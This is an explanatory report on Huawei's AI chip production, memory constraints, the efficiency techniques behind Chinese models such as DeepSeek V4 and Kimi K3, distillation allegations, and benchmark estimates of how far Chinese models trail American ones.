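Memory was harder to replace. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks in the Chinese stockpile. It shipped seven million of those in the month between the announcement of the American controls and the date they took full effect. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values that month's purchases at over $1 billion. The stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

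Huawei's 800,000 chips in 2025 were a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make by themselves. In 2026, about 510,000 of its chips still use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and those chips provide 43% of its computing power.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is nearly double the 2025 figure. The two closely agree on how many chips Chinese HBM could support, since Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei found a use for it.

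### Why Huawei split the Ascend 950

That job is prefill, the processing of the user's prompt. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In prefill the whole prompt is available from the start, so a chip can read each parameter from memory and apply it to a thousand tokens together. In decode the chip has to generate one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it, and it reads the parameters again for each one. It also has to read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the conversation.

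Applying one parameter to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If each parameter occupies one byte, prefill on a 1,000-token prompt involves 2,000 operations for every byte the chip reads, while decode for a single user involves two.

The 950PR can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 1.6 trillion bytes a second, or 625 operations per byte. Its arithmetic units limit its speed in prefill, so faster memory would hardly help there. In decode for one user, those units would be idle more than 99% of the time, waiting for data. The 950DT has the same arithmetic units but reads 4 trillion bytes a second, so it could decode up to 2.5 times as fast.

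Companies reduce this waste by having a chip answer many users at once, so that it reads the parameters once for all of them. The chip must still read each user's KV cache separately, so decode still needs fast memory. A data centre can therefore use 950PRs for prefill and pass the resulting cache to 950DTs to write the answers, which lets Huawei save its HBM for the chips that benefit most from it.

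Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own HBM technology. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, because its memory has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's and a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT was already making in quantity by early 2026.

The 950PR accounts for half of Huawei's chips this year and 43% of their total nominal computing power. But it can't fully replace the 950DT, which Huawei built for both training and decode.

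### What happens when the stockpile is gone

Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make up to 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, without smuggled memory or chips like the 950PR. It assumed that CXMT would start 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, would add a tenth as much. It allowed five months for a wafer of memory to end up in a finished AI chip.

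On these assumptions, Huawei would make just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is about as much as it will make this year from all sources, so even with a rapid expansion of Chinese HBM production, Huawei would need two years to return to its current output. Nvidia would by then be making nearly 100 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI treats this gap in computing power as the product of two gaps between the companies, one in usable HBM and the other in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

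| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | nearly 200-fold | about 100-fold |

This calculation gives a much larger gap for 2026 than the actual 25-fold gap because it leaves out most of the chips Huawei is making. The change by 2028 is more informative. If the ratio of computing power to memory stayed at 2.7, China's growing HBM supply would cut the total gap to about 30-fold. Epoch AI expects the gap to remain at about 100-fold because Nvidia's chips will improve much faster than Huawei's.

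The ninefold figure depends partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in the Rubin Ultra, its main chip in 2028, which it has yet to decide. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but early reports said the chip would have a terabyte. With a terabyte in each chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and the total gap would be closer to 25-fold.

Huawei could also pair more computing power with each gigabyte of HBM, but it would then need more processor silicon from SMIC for the same amount of memory, which brings back the problems of density and yield. Once Huawei has enough HBM, the manufacturing process again becomes the main limit on its output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei could smuggle ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

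### CFR's projection and Huawei's revised plans

In December 2025, CFR reached similar results by a simpler method, multiplying an assumed number of chips for each company by their speeds. In its aggressive case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Their total computing power would be 5% of that of Nvidia's chips in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With half as many Huawei chips, the share would be under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

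Huawei's share falls in these projections even though it doubles its production every year. Nvidia also increases production, by half each year, and its best chip goes from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times. CFR used these figures to argue against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so it had some reason to understate Huawei's capabilities, but it said its aggressive case was well above public estimates at the time. For 2025, that case matches Epoch AI's later estimate exactly. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is halfway between CFR's two cases.

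Huawei has since brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters earlier than CFR had assumed. But Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips, as Peddie noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said it could not even meet demand within China, according to the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026).

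An earlier launch of the 960DT will not increase total output much if memory stays scarce. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), three times as much as the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship this year. Huawei earlier planned for the 960 generation to have twice the computing power of the 950. The HBM for one 960DT could therefore supply three of those 950DTs, which together would have 1.5 times the computing power of the 960DT. Stan reported in November that Huawei had told some customers the 960DT would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

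### What peak speed leaves out

H100-equivalents measure only how fast a chip can calculate when it never has to wait for data. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more in decode. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak speed of a 950DT at 4-bit precision but only twice the bandwidth. Together, the chips Huawei is making in 2026 have between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total bandwidth, compared with less than 4% of its total computing power.

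Epoch AI suggested the two chips might offer equal bandwidth per dollar if a 950DT cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 cost $40,000. But Reuters reported a price of $37,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the B300 offers almost twice the bandwidth and about six times the computing power per dollar.

Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reported a much more favourable comparison. The Chinese developer MiniMax said that each 950DT running its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens a second, as many as rival models get from each chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems. M4 moves part of its KV cache to solid-state drives to save HBM. The claim is hard to interpret because it compares different models, and a model that needs less computation per token runs faster on any chip. Software also makes a large difference, as SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens a second per chip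 on a GB300 system with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

DeepSeek's researchers found that the older 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to CFR, compared with about 80% on paper. If that holds for other workloads, Epoch AI's estimate overstates what the 910Cs add to Huawei's output by about a third.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 across 16 racks. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, is supposed to link 8,192. It would have about 17 times the peak speed of a rack of B300s but use 114 times as many chips. All the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 of these systems.

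All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send data at the same time, each at 900 gigabytes a second to any other chip in the rack. The speed drops to 100 gigabytes a second when data leaves the rack, so engineers try to keep closely connected work inside it. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 also has a uniform speed between its chips, about 400 gigabytes a second per chip, but Epoch AI says Huawei cannot achieve this with thousands of chips.

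The Atlas 950 instead has several levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. This design suits mixture-of-experts models better than some others. These models consist of many separate parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. When the experts are spread over many chips, each chip stores and runs fewer of them, and the messages between chips are small. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well the full system performs. According to 三立新聞網, its next system, the Atlas 960, will link 4,096 chips instead of the 15,488 originally planned, which experts attribute to shortages of production capacity and HBM.

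Huawei's greatest practical weakness may be its software. Developers use Nvidia's CUDA platform to divide work among chips and keep them in use, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's software could improve faster than its hardware. Leading AI companies find faults in Nvidia's software by pushing it to its limits, and Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, since the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to get the most out of each chip. Huawei has open-sourced much of CANN, its software for programming Ascend chips, and changed the Ascend 950 to support the way programmers write code for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek is reportedly ordering 160,000 950DTs (AsiaAI.FYI, *DeepSeek's Huawei Order*,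 2026), half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

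## How do Chinese models improve without better chips?

A developer that cannot get faster chips can still train a better model by finding methods that need less computation. Chinese companies have invented some good methods of this kind and quickly adopted others. They have also put more computing power into each new generation of models, so better methods explain only part of their progress. It is harder to establish whether the chip shortage has made them more efficient than American companies, because American companies publish so little.

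### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less computation. If last year's methods needed 100 units of computation to train a model to some level and this year's need 25, the efficiency gain is fourfold. A developer using the new methods can do as much as it could have done with the old methods and four times the computing power. Researchers express this as effective compute:

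effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

Kimi K3 benefited from both better methods and more computation. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), changes in architecture, training and data made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. K3 also applies about 3.2 times as many parameters to each token. If Moonshot trained both models on the same amount of text, physical compute rose about 3.2-fold, and effective compute, which includes the efficiency gain, rose about eightfold (3.2 × 2.5). The extra computation would then have contributed slightly more than the better methods.

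Estimates of the whole field's yearly gain from better algorithms vary widely. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between two and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates two- to sixfold, and says the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes a threefold gain from algorithms, 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold from higher spending, which together increase effective compute about 11-fold a year. On those figures, algorithms contribute almost as much as hardware and spending combined.

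One reason for the uncertainty is that few companies disclose how much computation they use, and small samples can give absurd results. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in efficiency in a month, which would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year.

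The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation needed to train a model to each level of ability, which is the most relevant measure for a company trying to match an existing model. Such figures can overstate progress because, as Ho notes, researchers typically count only the computation used to train the new model, even if it learned from the outputs of a larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates seem to agree on a gain of three- or fourfold a year, but two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running it.

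Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the period, and better recipes gave 3.7-fold. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, partly because the models were too small to benefit from many newer techniques. Patel and Han think the main value of work on model design has been to make much larger training runs possible.

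### Using a small part of the model at a time

The leading Chinese models are all mixtures of experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and picks the few that will process it. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
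| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many, but that overstates the saving, because the resulting model would also have been better than V3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the true efficiency gain from mixtures of experts at about twofold, based on earlier studies.

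V4-Pro uses more parameters per token than V3, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the same formula, the training run took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about three times as many as V3's.

A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory. The router may send a token to any expert, so all of them have to be in memory, including the 96% or so that a given token does not use. The model therefore needs fewer processors but more memory than an ordinary model of similar quality. This is a drawback for anyone relying on Huawei's chips, because Huawei's worst shortage is memory.

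It also creates a scheduling problem. If the router keeps sending work to the same few experts, the chips holding them fall behind while the others sit idle. DeepSeek corrects this during training by lowering the scores of overused experts and raising those of neglected ones. For K3, Moonshot developed another method that calculates the corrections directly from the distribution of scores. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips.

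### Making long texts cheaper

Attention lets a model relate each token to the ones before it. In the original form of attention, the model compares every token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons and a text of a million tokens about 500 billion, so making a text 1,000 times as long requires about a million times as many comparisons. The KV cache, which stores intermediate results, also grows with the text.

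V4 uses two kinds of attention in different layers to reduce computation and memory use. Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and reads only the merged entries that seem most relevant to the current token. It also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed, since fine detail matters most there. Heavily compressed attention merges far more entries into each one and reads all the merged entries.

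With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and its cache is 10% as large. For V4-Flash, a smaller version, the figures are 10% and 7%. But on a short question, where attention is a small part of the computation, V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2 because it uses more parameters per token.

Moonshot took a different approach with K3. According to the model's published description, 69 of its 93 layers use what the company calls Kimi Delta Attention. These layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with each token, so their memory use does not grow as the text gets longer. Because a fixed-size summary cannot hold everything, the other 24 layers keep a growing cache that lets the model look up any earlier token.

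A smaller cache lets one chip serve more users at once and reduces the data the chip must read for each new token. These benefits are greatest on chips with little or slow memory.

### Using coarser numbers

A model can store each parameter with more or fewer bits. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in V3's training with 8-bit numbers, when 16 bits were common. Nvidia's chips of that generation can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

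V4 and K3 use only four bits for each parameter in their experts, which make up most of each model. This reduces K3's size to about 1.4 trillion bytes, from the 5.6 trillion it would take up with 16 bits per parameter. The version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT that Epoch AI expects to ship this year has about 96 gigabytes of memory, so storing K3's parameters would take 15 of these chips instead of 59, not counting the cache.

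Rounding numbers so coarsely introduces errors, so the developers also round the parameters during the later stages of training to let the model adapt. For now, the rounding mainly saves memory. DeepSeek points out that existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, although future chips could be a third more efficient at this mixed multiplication.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

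After a model has learned from text, the developer can train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding tasks. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, produced the reasoning models that write out their working at length before they answer.

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are right. Those three score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely and the other five less likely. The method saves memory and computation because it doesn't need the second model that many earlier methods used to predict how well each answer should score.

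For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialist models had learned.

According to Ho, early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times more training computation. But they write much longer answers, so each question takes more computation, which offsets part of the saving in training. More efficient attention reduces some of that extra computation, and DeepSeek gives this as a reason for redesigning attention in V4.

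### What DeepSeek V3's training cost left out

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost $5.576 million. It got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a little under two months.

The number is plausible for what it covers, and explaining it doesn't require a secret stock of chips. Dividing V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the chip time gives about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, which is one sixth of the H800's peak speed at 8-bit precision.

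But the $5.6 million was only the notional rent for the final training run. DeepSeek said in its report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excluded salaries and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. At the same assumed rate, renting that cluster for a full year would have cost $36 million. Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American AI companies when R1 came out in January 2025.

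### Why methods spread and machines do not

An American researcher, Keller Jordan, published a training method called Muon on his blog in late 2024. It changes how developers adjust a model's parameters after each batch of examples, so that the model learns more from the same text. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot modified Muon to make large training runs more stable and used it for K2, a model with a trillion parameters. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4, another of China's largest models, less than two years after Jordan published the method.

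Chinese companies also borrow from one another. K2's architecture closely resembled that of DeepSeek V3, which had come out seven months earlier. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report, the 24 layers of K3 that keep a growing cache use a compression method that DeepSeek introduced with V2. DeepSeek in turn took an idea from ByteDance for passing information between layers, found that it made training unstable in deep models, and added a mathematical constraint to fix the instability.

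Open weights speed up improvement because competitors can run a model, take it apart and build on it. Companies also hire each other's staff. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies came close to the best open models in only about six months, and that some started building such models only after DeepSeek's success.

Keeping a method secret gives only limited protection, because competitors who know that an approach works also know where to look. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how competitors repeatedly work out and reproduce a leading company's advances. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after the preview of o1.

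A copied program works as well as the original from the first day, but an EUV machine is much harder to copy. It has more than 100,000 parts, and some of the most important, including the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, come from companies that took decades to learn how to make them. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not use EUV in volume production until about 13 years later. Even a factory that owns the machine has to process many wafers to learn how to get good yields. A complete set of drawings would not replace that experience.

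Training data spreads less easily than methods. Ho says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and do not publish it. A competitor can get some of the benefit by training on answers from these companies' models.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

This technique, called distillation, is an ordinary method that companies also use on their own models, as DeepSeek did when it combined V4's specialists. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation.

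Distilling a competitor's model is harder than distilling one's own. When DeepSeek trains V4 to imitate its own specialists, it can compare the probabilities that both models assign to every possible next token. A customer of a closed American model generally receives only the finished text, which contains much less information about how the model works.

The amount of text obtained through distillation is also small. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Michael Horowitz cites American companies' allegations of more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or a thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used for V4's initial training. Distillation on this scale could not replace initial training, but it could help afterwards,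 when a developer needs fewer examples, but good ones, of how to write code or carry out a long task.

Distillation reduces the cost of reaching a level of ability that another model already has, but by itself it does not take a developer beyond the best existing models. It also does not give the developer any more chips for serving its users.

The US government has treated training on American models' outputs as a serious threat. In April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House accused Chinese organisations of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of the practice. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the agencies' claim that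 the companies had bought subscriptions in bulk since 2024 and trained on the outputs, obtaining "capabilities worth billions". The agencies also said this had let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to its own scientific work.

The agencies' point about cost is consistent with the calculation above, because DeepSeek could have counted its chip hours correctly and still benefited from data that cost somebody else far more to produce. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argues for stricter controls on China's access to American technology, thinks distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research. He gives no calculation to support this.

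In April, Jessica Brandt, another fellow at the council, wrote that companies that distilled American models faced few meaningful consequences, and she proposed sanctions and trade restrictions against those companies. By November, The Business Times was reporting that a US crackdown on distillation, along with the new chip rules, threatened the development of Chinese models.

K3 suggests that such a crackdown would have limited effect. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation played at most a relatively small part in the model's success, which it attributes to steady work on data, algorithms and scale. The timing supports this. K3 outranked Opus 4.8, whose successor was only about a month old, so Moonshot had little time to learn from a stronger Anthropic model. But Moonshot could still have distilled particular skills at which the American models were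 better.

### Has scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient?

Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories found forms of attention that need less computation because they had less computing power, while American laboratories at first just used more computing power. Liu (2026) reports in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that K3 renewed the debate about whether China can use such methods to overcome its limited access to advanced chips.

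V3 is the clearest case of a restriction leading to a new technique. Nvidia had given the H800 slow connections under the 2022 export rules, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and limited how many machines could hold the experts for any one token. This kept the chips busy. The engineering was impressive, but a company with better chips would not have needed some of it. DeepSeek dropped the limit on machines in V4.

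The broader claim requires a comparison with American companies, which do not publish their architectures. McGuire thinks V4 shows Chinese laboratories largely keeping pace with efficiency gains that closed American ones are also making. American companies also have reason to seek these gains, since they pay for the computation behind every answer they serve.

Low prices do not settle how Chinese models improve without better chips either. A company that measures AI use in businesses told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. But prices also reflect profit margins, possible subsidies and model size. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not launched as a discount alternative to American models.

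There is also evidence that having less computing power makes algorithmic progress harder. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and measured how much more computation it needed without them. Most of the improvements had cut the computation needed by less than half. They also found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, an older type of model that reads text one token at a time, grew with the amount of computation.

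By one estimate, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 yielded only about a 20-fold gain for models trained with 10^16 operations, but a 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of text account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers with more computing power therefore got much more out of the same ideas.

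These figures are rough. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, so most of the 3,360-fold gain is an extrapolation. The leading Chinese companies are also large by this standard, since V4's training run used about 750 times the computation of that 2023 budget. Both of the big changes are public, so the finding matters more for future discoveries. A method that helps only in large models may look useless in a small experiment, so a company without enough chips may never find it. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem of ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company needs large experiments to detect either problem.

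*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only as long as the developer has enough training computation to use them. Beyond that point, better algorithms would not help a Chinese company until it got more chips.

Could a company make up for missing chips by employing more or better researchers? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how far researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more strongly companies responded by using more of it per researcher, the more easily one could apparently stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ:

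ln(research compute / researchers) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

A value above 1 means researchers and compute are good substitutes, and a value near 0 means extra researchers are of little use without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu first got 2.58, which would favor a company with many talented researchers and few chips. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero.

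They do not know which version is right, and they have only 27 yearly observations from four companies. They also had to assume, from a press report about OpenAI, that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training. But if experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, Chinese companies are at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

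A company can reduce this disadvantage by adopting methods that a competitor has already shown to work in a large model, because it avoids many of the failed experiments. This would explain how Chinese developers can stay within months of the best American models with far fewer chips. It also suggests that the shortage limits their ability to make major discoveries first more than their ability to copy other companies' discoveries.

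## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

Most broad tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American models on the market. The estimate depends heavily on which skills a test covers and whether developers could prepare for it. In July, one popular index put the gap at five to seven weeks, but the leading American models scored more than twice as high as their Chinese rival on a hacking test.

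### How many tests become one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because a test that is hard for today's models will be easy for next year's. Averaging several benchmarks doesn't work well either when models have taken different tests, because a model that took only the hard ones would look worse than it is.

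Item response theory, a method from the design of exams, gets round this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses a simple version:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. If its capability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. A program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. This accounts for how hard each model's tasks were, so the models don't all have to take the same tests.

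The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The independent blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that each benchmark gets two numbers, the capability at which a model would score 50% and a slope for how quickly scores rise with capability. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

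Both methods summarize a model's abilities in one number, so a model that is excellent at coding and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill.

### From points to months

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, counting differences of up to one point as ties. The lag is the time between the two dates. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

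Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag had grown to more than eight months.

Small revisions to the scores can change the lag a lot. Epoch AI first gave DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of 144.6 and later raised it to 146.5. That put V3.2 within a point of o3, which counts as a tie. If GPT-5 was the next clearly better American model, the lag on V3.2's release date falls from seven and a half months to about four. The confidence interval for the revised score runs from 143 to 152, a range that took the best American models seven or eight months to cover in 2025. The average over three years is therefore much more reliable than the lag for any one model.

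Epoch AI's newer figure, from May 2026, is four months, but it measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. That comparison overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models, because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The overlap is partial because Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released some open models.

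Over the same months, the open models were an average of eight points behind, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain, but the lag was only four months because American progress was uneven. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored no higher than GPT-5 had in August, but by March GPT-5.4 Pro was eight points ahead of it. When the leading models improve quickly, a given gap in ability corresponds to fewer months, so the lag can shrink even while the gap grows.

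### The American government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows the share of tasks that V4 and two American models each solved.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
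| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI fitted a statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

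DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months. The benchmark results it chose to publish suggested a smaller gap. CAISI read them as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

Most of the disagreement comes from three benchmarks. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own results. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the other six and is at most five points behind on the remaining two. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field. If only these nine counted, the three on which V4 did badly would carry half the weight.

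CAISI found a similar pattern in its earlier test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025. K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one mathematics competition, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%.

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. When CAISI released its evaluation, it had not yet published a full description of PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language. V4's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls and so has an interest in how well they seem to work.

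Some of these objections have good answers. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The ARC-AGI-2 questions come from a private foundation, and V4 did worse on them, relative to Opus 4.6, than on either benchmark that CAISI built. V4's weakness on unfamiliar problems therefore seems real. The eight-month figure is less certain because it depends on giving abstract puzzles and hacking as much weight as science or mathematics.

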